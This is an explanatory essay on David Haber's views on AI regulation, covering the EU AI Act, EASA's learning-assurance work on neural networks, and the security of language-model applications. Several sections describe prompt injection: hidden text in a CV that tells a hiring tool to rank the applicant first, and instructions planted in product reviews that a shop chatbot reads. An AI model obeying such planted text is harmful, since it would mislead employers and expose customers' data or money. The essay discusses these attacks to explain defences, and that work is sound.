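# David Haber on the EU AI Act and the regulation of AI security

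## Who David Haber is and what the EU AI Act requires

David Haber is a computer scientist who co-founded Lakera, a Zurich company that protects applications built on language models. Haber is now vice-president of AI security at the cybersecurity company Check Point. Haber supports regulating artificial intelligence, but wants regulators and engineers to develop the rules by working through real uses, and to apply them to systems as people run them in practice. Haber's writing centres on the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024.

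### Career and writings

Haber came to AI regulation from aviation, an industry that already had strict rules. His profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists a computer science degree from Imperial College London and a post as Head of AI at Daedalean, which develops machine learning for aircraft. Daedalean's 2020 project with the European aviation regulator gave Haber his first example to use in arguments about AI regulation.

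In 2021 Haber started Lakera with Matthias Kraft and Mateo Rojas-Carulla. On its website, Lakera quotes Haber as saying that the founders' earlier work in aerospace, healthcare and finance had taught them to build safety and security into every step of development and operation, and that other industries now needed the same standards. Lakera became known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. The company says it has collected more than 35 million data points on attacks.

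Check Point bought Lakera in 2025. In a March 2026 press release, Check Point (2026) quoted Haber as saying that organisations need not only safe models but also "runtime control over how AI behaves inside real environments", meaning control while the system is running. The release announced a Check Point product that is sold to provide this control. For years, Haber's commercial interest has matched Haber's view of where the danger lies. This doesn't count against the view, but readers should know about it.

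Haber's public record on regulation is small, and only two pieces carry his name alone. *Why We Need Concrete Use Cases for Successful AI Regulation*, an essay that followed the Commission's 2021 proposal, calls regulations "fundamentally a good thing" and asks how to make them efficient. Haber (2024), a *Fortune* article dated 3 January, discusses what the Act would mean for businesses. He also co-signed an action plan with others. The rest consists of short quotations, mostly in company material, which add less than their number suggests. The one in Lakera's guide to the Act, for example, repeats a sentence from the *Fortune* article almost word for word. There may be more signed work, since the trade publication SC Media has a contributor profile for him, *David Haber*.

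In a post from late 2023, Lakera wrote that its founding team had helped to lay the foundations for the AI Act "over the last decade". This is a broad claim by a company about itself, and the Commission had proposed the Act only two years earlier.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the criteria are risk and use case rather than technical architecture. The same language model can be subject to hardly any requirements in a video game and a great many in a hiring tool.

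The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The next level, high risk, includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. For example, anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk, and the Act places no specific requirements on them.

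Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by product safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive areas such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, make human oversight possible and show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

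The Act leaves the regulation of aircraft to aviation law, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft, non-binding guidelines on how far the list of high-risk uses reaches. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, the Commission would judge a system's purpose by the provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising taken together. A company that markets an assistant as good for everything could not avoid the high-risk rules just because its terms of service forbid use in hiring. The Commission would also treat several AI components as one system if their combined output materially influences a high-risk decision. A company could therefore not defend a software agent, which chains many steps together, by arguing that each step was harmless by itself.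 The Commission makes an exception for systems that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but interprets it narrowly.

Large language models fit badly into a scheme built on uses, because they have no single use. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The annex titles listed by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, show that the makers of such models must write technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on them. The makers also have copyright duties and must publish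 a summary of their training data. They have further obligations for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

The Act assigns different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. If a startup builds a CV-sorting tool on a large AI laboratory's language model and sells the tool to a supermarket chain, the laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose model, the startup is the provider of a high-risk system, and the chain is a deployer. The startup has most of the high-risk duties. If the chain puts its own brand on the tool or modifies it substantially, it can become a provider too.

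The Act applies to a provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It covers Swiss companies that do so, even though Switzerland is outside the EU.

The maximum fines follow the same structure. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). For breaches of most other duties, it is €15 million or 3%, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024). The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same €15 million or 3% if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to its text of *Article 101*. The maximums are lower for smaller companies. In both tiers, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €2 billion in turnover could in principle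 be fined €140 million for a banned practice and €60 million for most other breaches.

### The timetable in December 2026

Only some of these requirements apply so far. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes the EU made in July 2026.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
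| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices; general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement for general-purpose models, bans and transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of a transition period for marking AI-generated content |
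| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The last two rows show the postponed dates. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. When Chambers' guide appeared in May 2026, the institutions had only a political agreement to move the first of these dates to December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the start by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

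The reason given in the regulation is late preparation. Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards to follow. These are European technical standards, and once the EU has officially listed them, those who comply with them are presumed to meet the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, which its research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. National authorities were also late.

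The Commission at first wanted the high-risk duties to start when standards and other aids were ready. Parliament and Council refused and wrote fixed dates into the law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A further delay in the standards would therefore not postpone the duties by itself, and companies could have to meet them without the intended technical guidance.

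A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The order of these dates matters for Haber's position because he thinks much of the danger lies in the application. The laboratory in the example above has had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026. The startup that turned the laboratory's model into a hiring tool has another year before the high-risk requirements apply to it.

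### Robustness, AI security and prompt injection

Haber's career moved from AI robustness to AI security, two properties that are easy to confuse. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly under errors, faults and unfamiliar inputs. Security is its protection against people who try to make it misbehave or leak data. The 2026 regulation lists "poor robustness or accuracy" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" separately among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

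The hiring tool can fail in both ways. Suppose a well-qualified applicant sends a CV in an unusual two-column layout, and the software jumbles the dates and ranks them at the bottom. This is a robustness failure, because nobody meant any harm. Another applicant might add white text on a white background, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the software to rank them first. If the software follows the instruction, that is a security failure.

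The white line is a case of prompt injection, which is text planted in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the developer's instructions and the material to be processed reach the model together as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words are instructions and which are data. An attacker can type the instructions in directly, as Gandalf's players do, or leave them in a document, web page or email that the application will read later. The second method is more troubling for a business because the attacker never needs an account with the system, and the employee who opens the document may notice nothing.

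Robustness tests do not measure security well. An engineer can run the hiring tool on thousands of ordinary CVs, find that it misreads one in a thousand, and let the employer decide whether that is good enough. But an attacker tries wordings until one works, then reuses or publishes it, so the failure rate under ordinary conditions is a poor guide to the failure rate under attack.

The damage an injection does also depends on the product around the model. A planted sentence can do limited harm in a program that only drafts text for a person to check, but it may cause a data leak or a theft in one that can send email, query a customer database or make payments. Tests of the model alone cannot measure that difference, because the permissions belong to the application.

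## The 2020 aviation project and the 2021 essay on the Commission's proposal

In July 2019 Daedalean began a joint project with a regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The partners studied what evidence could show that a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples, is safe enough to fly. Haber, then Daedalean's head of machine learning, led the work for the company, and Guillaume Soudain led it for EASA. After ten months the partners had a 135-page report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. They published 104 pages of it in March 2020, according to the report on a follow-up project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024).

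### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit neural networks

Aviation engineers normally show that software is safe by controlling how they write it. They state what the system must do, break that down into requirements for each part, write code for each requirement, and test the parts and the whole against the requirements. They draw this process as a V, with the requirements running down the left side to the code at the bottom and the tests running up the right. An inspector can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves.

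That question has no answer for a neural network, because nobody writes a rule for recognising a runway. Engineers collect pictures of runways, and a training program adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels on the pictures. No single weight corresponds to a requirement. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, describes a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development, and considers the existing software standards insufficient for that reason. According to the partners' press release, which appears in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), engineers also struggle to describe completely what the network is meant to do, to predict or explain its behaviour, and to rule out that it has learned something nobody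 intended.

The partners proposed *learning assurance*, which adds control over data and training to the usual control over requirements and code. The V-shaped diagram of the development process becomes a W, because training and checking the network add a second descent and climb in the middle.

### Learning assurance on the landing system

Daedalean supplied its own visual landing system as the example. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the ground ahead, a neural network locates the runway, and the system shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA went through this example objective by objective and added results from a 2022 report on the same system by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

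The engineers first specify that the system has to work for small private aircraft and hard-surfaced runways, in daylight and clear weather. They then turn this into measurable conditions such as altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, time of day, and the brightness and contrast of the camera image. The network receives only colour images of 512 by 512 pixels taken under those conditions, and the company has to show that the network works across all of them.

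The engineers then build the datasets. People mark the four corners of the runway in every image, and reviewers check the marks by hand and with statistical sampling. The engineers divide the images into training, tuning and final test sets, and make sure the final test includes runways the network has never seen, because otherwise a network could pass by memorising a few airports. A separate group prepares the test set and keeps it from the developers. In the landing example, nobody labelled the test set until the test phase began.

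Next the engineers choose a type of network and a measure of error, train the network, and repeat the training on different portions of the data. If the results vary a lot, the network depends too heavily on a few images. The final test gives an error rate, but EASA wants to know the rate on future images. It therefore asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network could do in service than in the test.

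According to Airscope, the 2020 report used performance and safety assessments to define failure tolerances and dataset sizes for each level of safety. A textbook bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how the two are connected. If a network fails on a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent test images, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true failure rate $p$ satisfies

$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

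A margin of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 images, and a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. Images from the same landing resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. The bound also holds only if the images encountered in service come from the same distribution as the test images.

Testing alone can't establish that the network is safe enough. EASA assumes that the landing system could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", the class just below catastrophic. The customary limit for such failures on a large airliner is one in ten million flight hours, with looser limits for small aircraft. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the airliner limit, a company relying only on testing would need about 30 million hours without a failure.

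The rest of the system has to make up for the safety the network lacks. Conventional software combines the network's successive estimates, which keeps errors from building up over time. The system switches off its guidance if incoming images differ too much from the kind it was developed for, or if its uncertainty is too high. The pilot sees an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners, and can judge whether they are in the right place.

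The engineers then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. Cima and colleagues include running time, memory use and accuracy in this check. An independent review then confirms that the developers used the data correctly and that the data covered the required conditions. The engineers also test the complete system against the original requirements.

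In a presentation that November, EASA (2020) concluded from the project that a guarantee of generalisation is crucial and that traditional safety assessment works for neural networks with some adaptations. Haber said in the press release that "more work is required to bring neural networks to full certification". The later record supports this. According to EASA, neither the 2020 report nor the FAA's set out all the requirements a real assessment would need, and the FAA test flights used uncertified commercial hardware. The system only displayed information to the pilot. If Daedalean had connected it to an autopilot, EASA would have had to consider more severe failures.

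### The 2021 essay

Haber had moved to Lakera by the time he responded to the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. He defends regulation as "fundamentally a good thing", citing rules that people no longer notice, such as those for tap water, over-the-counter drugs and aircraft. (He says flying became ten times safer within "half a decade"; half a century would be closer.) He then rejects both the view that "we are already massively over-regulating" and the view that "we should've introduced new AI regulations yesterday". He thinks neither deals with the complexity of AI. This position is a little too easy, since someone can reject both views and still have no opinion on how strict the rules should be. The essay is more useful when it discusses how to turn a general law into instructions that an engineer can follow.

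The Commission had proposed one law for all industries. Haber thought the EU was unlikely to adopt it in that form, because in sectors with a long history of regulation, such as aviation and healthcare, the new rules would have to "fit in" with the old ones.

He offers three lessons from working with regulators. Startups, AI experts and regulators should work together, ideally in the same place, so that regulators "speak a bit more AI" and innovators "speak a bit more regulations". Industries should adopt what he calls adaptive governance, in which the rules set out principles and the guidance offers concrete suggestions and changes with the technology. Most importantly, regulators and developers should try out high-level proposals on real use cases, find the problems, and use what they learn to write guidance that they can then generalise to other uses.

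Haber refers to aviation and healthcare several times in the essay, but never applies a proposed rule to a particular system. The landing system is the best available case for testing his argument.

### Civil aviation in the final Act

Haber's expectation about aviation was correct. Only a few articles of the amended law, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), apply directly to AI in aircraft. They are mainly the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and the articles that amend other laws. The high-risk duties apply to aircraft makers only through aviation rules, in which the Commission must take those duties into account under *Article 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

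In July 2026 the EU extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls the change a technical correction, which leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the change is meant to apply the high-risk requirements consistently in civil aviation.

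It was a safe prediction, though, because the Commission's 2021 proposal already treated the aviation regulation as a separate sectoral framework, as EASA noted in its concept paper. In healthcare, by contrast, makers of AI medical devices have to meet the Act's own high-risk requirements as well as medical-device law, although they can combine some of the paperwork.

Machinery is better evidence for Haber's view because lawmakers changed their minds about it. They first placed it under the full high-risk regime, then moved it to the sectoral approach in 2026, citing possible overlap between the AI Act and the machinery regulation. The Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into machinery law, in rules that should apply by August 2028.

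In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes them as a new horizontal framework for all aviation sectors, which a second proposal will link to existing aviation rules. Aviation is thus getting its own general AI rules, which EASA has to fit into the older rules domain by domain.

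### How EASA reused the landing example

The guidance EASA wrote after 2020 supports Haber's advice to test proposals on real cases. According to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance*, EASA drew on both joint studies for the draft guidance it released in April 2021. That draft included the landing system as a use case. The example takes up about fourteen pages of the March 2024 concept paper, which also includes others, such as a Boeing system for taxiing aircraft. EASA says it uses such cases to test whether its objectives are practical, and doesn't expect each case to meet all of them.

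Cima and colleagues later corrected a misleading passage in the 2020 report about when developers may use the test set. Their project examined a different product, a system that detects other aircraft. They also worked out steps that the first project had covered only in general terms, such as moving a trained network onto aircraft hardware.

Daedalean supplied the example, helped write the method, and hoped to sell products that EASA would judge by that method. Making rules this way is risky because a regulator that learns about a technology from one company may come to see that company's way of building it as the right one.

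Publishing the method offers some protection, since outsiders can try it. The FAA tested whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of its certification rules, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, but it did so with Daedalean and on the same landing system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) is a more independent trial, applying an extended version of the process to a network that gives collision-avoidance advice.

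Working through cases is also slow. EASA published the first report in March 2020, and in September 2026 it still described its guidance as a proposed issue and its detailed specifications as a proposed amendment (EASA, 2026).

### Principles and certainty for small companies

Haber wants regulators to stop relying on "exhaustive rules and unbending guidelines", but a small company might prefer to have them. With a detailed rule, the company knows when it has done enough. Under a principle, the authority decides, and a startup that guesses wrong may not survive. For example, EASA requires an applicant to provide a generalisation bound, but sets no universal figure for it and warns that following the paper does not guarantee approval.

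Haber anticipates part of this objection in his essay by asking for concrete suggestions along with the principles. Aviation law already combines the two. The binding rule states the aim, and EASA publishes "acceptable means of compliance" that describe one way to reach it. A company that wants a safe route can follow them, and one with a better idea can propose another way and show that it meets the same aim. Harmonised standards are supposed to serve the same purpose under the AI Act.

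That reply holds only if someone writes the second layer in time. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but most of the standards that should explain what is appropriate were still missing when the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Daedalean didn't have to wait for a standard because it had ten months with EASA's specialists, which no authority can offer to every startup with a CV-sorting tool. Aircraft makers are also few and need approval before anything flies, while most providers of the listed high-risk systems assess their own products. Principles without finished guidance give these providers little certainty, so the objection to Haber is stronger than the reply on this point.

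In its September 2026 paper, EASA argues for reducing the burden by matching the effort required to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. A tool may then need no formal qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. A small company could plan around such a rule, provided its customers actually check the output.

### From runways to language models

In the 2020 press release, Haber said the project could pave the way for machine learning in safety-critical applications "in aviation and beyond". Much of learning assurance is hard to apply to language models, which Lakera's customers use. The landing system receives one kind of picture under listed conditions, and the correct answer for each picture is the position of four corners. The developers of a hiring tool can't list all the conditions, because applicants can write whatever they choose, and can't label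 all the answers, because two experienced recruiters may disagree about the right ranking.

The bound on the failure rate assumes that inputs in service resemble those in the test, but an attacker chooses inputs that break this assumption. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may not help much, since a planted instruction can be ordinary prose.

The aviation work adds little on AI security. EASA asks applicants to identify security threats specific to machine learning, counter them, and verify that the countermeasures work. But the security discussion in the landing example covers stored data and training on cloud computers, and leaves out the possibility that someone paints false runway markings on a field. Haber's essay doesn't mention attackers.

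EASA has extended its method cautiously. It left language models out of the 2024 concept paper and planned to widen the scope in later issues. In June 2026 it expanded the draft guidance to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. That September it still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at a conference.

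The aviation method treats the network as a component that will sometimes fail, and this is the part that carries over best. The developer of a hiring tool can do the same by keeping the task narrow, denying the model permission to send email or change records, recording what it does, and leaving the decision to a person. These measures limit the damage from a prompt injection even if nobody knows how often one will succeed. They give weaker assurance than aviation requires, because they don't produce a failure rate. They also suit some products better than others, since a company can deny email access to a CV-sorting tool but not to an assistant whose job is to answer email.

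## The 2023 negotiations and the security of deployed AI applications

Large language models did not fit the Commission's 2021 proposal, which regulated AI by use. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament wrote a separate article, Article 28b, for the companies that make such models. The Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Haber's second involvement with the law began with Article 28b.

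### What Article 28b would have required

Article 28b covered "foundation models", which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Before releasing one, a provider would have had to show through design, testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced foreseeable dangers to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The model had to maintain appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider also had to check its training data for bias, write instructions for companies building on the model, and register the model in an EU database.

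These duties applied to foundation models of every size, including those released under open-source licences. Providers of models that generate text, images or video also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Companies that only used a foundation model fell outside the article, as the law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains. But startups often build applications on a model that they access through a laboratory's programming interface, and Sidley thought that both the startup and the laboratory would probably count as providers in that case. The Parliament's text also placed the extra duties for generative AI on anyone who "specialise[s]" a foundation model into a generative system.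 A startup that adapted a laboratory's model to draft legal letters might therefore have had to summarise training data that only the laboratory had seen.

The Parliament did offer startups some help. A laboratory whose model went into a high-risk system would have had to give the system's provider the technical information the provider needed to comply. If a larger supplier imposed unfair terms on a startup in a contract for parts of such a system, those terms would not have been binding. The final Act has no equivalent of the contract rule.

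### The roundtable of 9 October 2023

Lakera's *Navigating the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2023) reports that the Parliament hosted a roundtable on the governance of general-purpose AI on 9 October 2023, with policymakers, business leaders, large model providers and researchers taking part. It also reports that Haber was invited to a Parliament meeting that month, presumably the same event, to share technical insights on what Article 28b could mean for enterprises and startups. The post doesn't report what he said.

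The claim that Haber advised the EU on the AI Act rests on his and Lakera's word, since no independent record of his part in the roundtable is known. The claim is plausible, as Lakera names Kai Zenner, a Parliament adviser who worked on the Act, among the experts it talked to. But speaking at a roundtable is a much smaller role than advising on a law, and there is no evidence that Haber's remarks changed the text. His documented work with an EU body is the EASA project, which produced a learning assurance method that went into aviation guidance.

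Lakera's post also describes Article 28b inaccurately. It presents the article as requiring enterprises to manage the risks of the foundation models they use, but the Parliament had placed that duty on the models' providers. The mistake made the law look more urgent for the enterprises Lakera sells to.

### The six-point plan

The UK's AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, concentrated on misuse of the most capable models and on humans losing control of them. Haber published an action plan the same day with John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the British IT company Kainos, and Suzanne Brink, who managed data ethics there. In *Navigating the present to safeguard the future*, Haber, Sotiropoulos and Brink (2023) considered the summit's priorities sensible but thought that policy would take too long. They proposed six measures that companies and policymakers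 could adopt in the meantime. The plan is mostly practical advice and only partly a proposal for rules.

The authors first recommend that makers of foundation models test them thoroughly before release, including by red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would. They want this for both proprietary and open-source models, since the negotiations had left the treatment of open models uncertain. In their plan, companies that adapt and deploy a model should do their own red teaming and then monitor the model in use. The authors also want companies of all sizes to be able to test "at an application level", meaning the whole product with its data, tools and users.

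The plan recommends that developers use the Top 10 for language-model applications as a list of likely failures to test for. The list comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its entries include prompt injection and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power to act than its task requires. Sotiropoulos was one of the list's core experts.

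Several organisations were writing such lists at the same time. The paper warned that conflicting terms, contradictory ways of reporting vulnerabilities and inconsistent defences could confuse developers, and called for OWASP, the US standards agency NIST and others to align their work. For example, a developer who finds the same weakness under different names may fix it more than once, or assume that someone else has covered it.

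The plan then calls for investment in automated defences, on the grounds that standards have little value if they are hard to implement. It names Lakera as a supplier of tools that test and protect language-model applications.

The last two measures are to combine security with ethics and to build both into a project from the start, beginning with a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack the system and how. For the first measure, the authors cite an analysis of 106 AI incidents between 2011 and 2022, in which 50% concerned privacy, 31% bias and 14% explainability. These figures support their point that a system can be secure and still treat people unfairly. The figures can't show how common attacks on language models were, because the analysis ends just as companies were starting to deploy these models.

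### What the final Act asks of model makers

Unlike the Parliament, the Council had wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, and to leave the details to later Commission rules. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the Spanish presidency of the Council suggested tiers in October 2023, with transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones. A month later the presidency combined the two institutions' approaches in a draft attached to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

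That November draft came close to the plan's first demand, since it would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. In the political agreement of 8 December, negotiators kept this duty only for models with "systemic risk", according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Other providers only have to document their testing and its results. The negotiators also widened the stricter class by lowering the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to belong to it, from $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in the draft to $10^{25}$.

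Article 55 of the final Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the law firm CMS. The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers that sign the Act's code of practice must keep out intruders until they publicly release the model or retire it, and must submit a safety and security report before release. Such measures make a model harder to steal, but a company that builds on the model learns very little from them about whether its own application will resist prompt injection.

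Article 55 applies to both open and closed models, as proposed in the plan. Below the threshold, the Act doesn't require red teaming for either, and it exempts open-source models from most of the documentation duties. There is a good argument for testing open models before release, because the developer can't recall or repair the copies that people have downloaded. But a small open-source project may have no income to pay for tests, and outsiders can examine an open model themselves. The Act's compromise is reasonable for dangers that grow with a model's capability, but it does less about prompt injection, which also affects small models.

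### Article 15 and the missing cybersecurity standard

Article 15 of the Act regulates the security of applications, but only for high-risk systems. These must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. For robustness, they must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. For cybersecurity, they must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

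The article doesn't mention prompt injection. Its closest wording covers inputs designed to make the model err. That phrase suits the older attack of adding faint noise to a photograph so that software misreads it, whereas a language model that follows a planted instruction has interpreted it correctly. The draft harmonised standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, closes this gap by defining both direct prompt injection, which the attacker types in, and indirect prompt injection, which is planted in data.

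Under the draft, a provider first describes the system's circumstances and lists what needs protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, and chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and contain each kind of attack. Testing includes adversarial tests and red teaming, with stated criteria for passing and assumptions about what the attacker knows. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The drafters say no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. They also allow providers of systems that aren't high-risk to use the standard.

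This is very close to what Haber and his co-authors asked for. Its one weakness is that the draft devotes about a page to threats specific to generative models and about eleven pages to older kinds of attack.

The cybersecurity standard is also late. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The cybersecurity draft was open for comment from May to 30 July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The standards catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the projected publication date.

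A published standard gives companies legal protection only after the Commission has checked that it reflects the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This took about three months for the quality management standard, which was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would take effect in April 2027, less than eight months before the first high-risk duties apply.

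### A shop's chatbot

Suppose an online shop builds a customer service chatbot on an AI lab's language model. The chatbot can look up orders and addresses, change deliveries and issue small refunds. It also reads product reviews to answer questions about the goods.

The shop is the provider of this system, since it built the chatbot and runs it under its own name. Customer service isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 doesn't apply. The shop must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must generally mark generated text so that software can detect it. The laboratory must supply documentation about the model and test it adversarially if it poses systemic risk. The Act doesn't require anyone to test whether a stranger can use the chatbot to obtain a customer's address.

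EU data protection law fills part of this gap by requiring the shop to protect personal data in proportion to the risk. The law covers the address but is less help with a fraudulent refund, and it doesn't specify tests for language models.

Under Haber's plan, the shop would start with a threat model. An attacker might type instructions into the chat or plant them in a product review. The first attack is fairly easy to contain if ordinary software checks who has logged in and gives the chatbot only that customer's record, since the attacker can then reach only their own data. The planted review is harder to contain because the chatbot may read it while serving someone else. Following the OWASP entry on excessive agency, the shop would ask whether the chatbot needs to issue refunds at all, or whether an employee could approve them. The shop would then attack the finished product with its database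 and tools connected, fix what failed, and keep monitoring it after launch.

If the shop later uses the chatbot to assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that is a listed high-risk use. Article 15 will then apply from December 2027, although the chatbot is just as vulnerable to planted text as it was before. EU lawmakers had a reason to base the duties on use, since applying all the high-risk duties to every shop's chatbot would cost most shops far more than they could justify. But a system's access to data and power to act show better than its use how much damage an attacker can do, and the Act gives them little weight outside the listed uses.

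The UK chose guidance that applies more widely. In January 2025 its government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with thirteen principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should test models and applications before release, and operators should test them before deployment. They should also give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide, which includes an example of a chatbot built on an outside company's model. The shop would find most of the plan's security advice there in more detail, but no authority would fine it for ignoring the code.

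### Runtime control of agents

By 2026 Haber was applying the same argument to agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools. In the March press release for its AI Defense Plane, Check Point quoted him as saying that the problem had moved from "what AI says" to "what AI can do". He therefore said that organisations need runtime control as well as safe models. The shop, for example, might use software that checks each refund the chatbot tries to make and blocks suspicious ones.

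The technical point is sound, since a test before launch can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take in a changing environment. But Haber was promoting a product, and the release doesn't propose any law. It announces modules for supervising employees' use of AI, controlling agents and red teaming, and claims a response time of under 50 milliseconds.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also treat an agent as a whole rather than step by step, but only to determine whether it is high-risk. An agent that only handles refunds stays outside the high-risk class however many tools it uses, so the guidelines don't provide the control that Haber describes.

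### Lakera's interest in the plan

The obvious objection to the 2023 plan is that Haber recommended what his company sold. The plan names Lakera under automated defences, and Lakera's summary two days later named its product, Lakera Guard, instead. The same post advertised Lakera's red teaming service. Kainos also had an interest, since the plan gives it as an example of a company that delivers AI securely and ethically.

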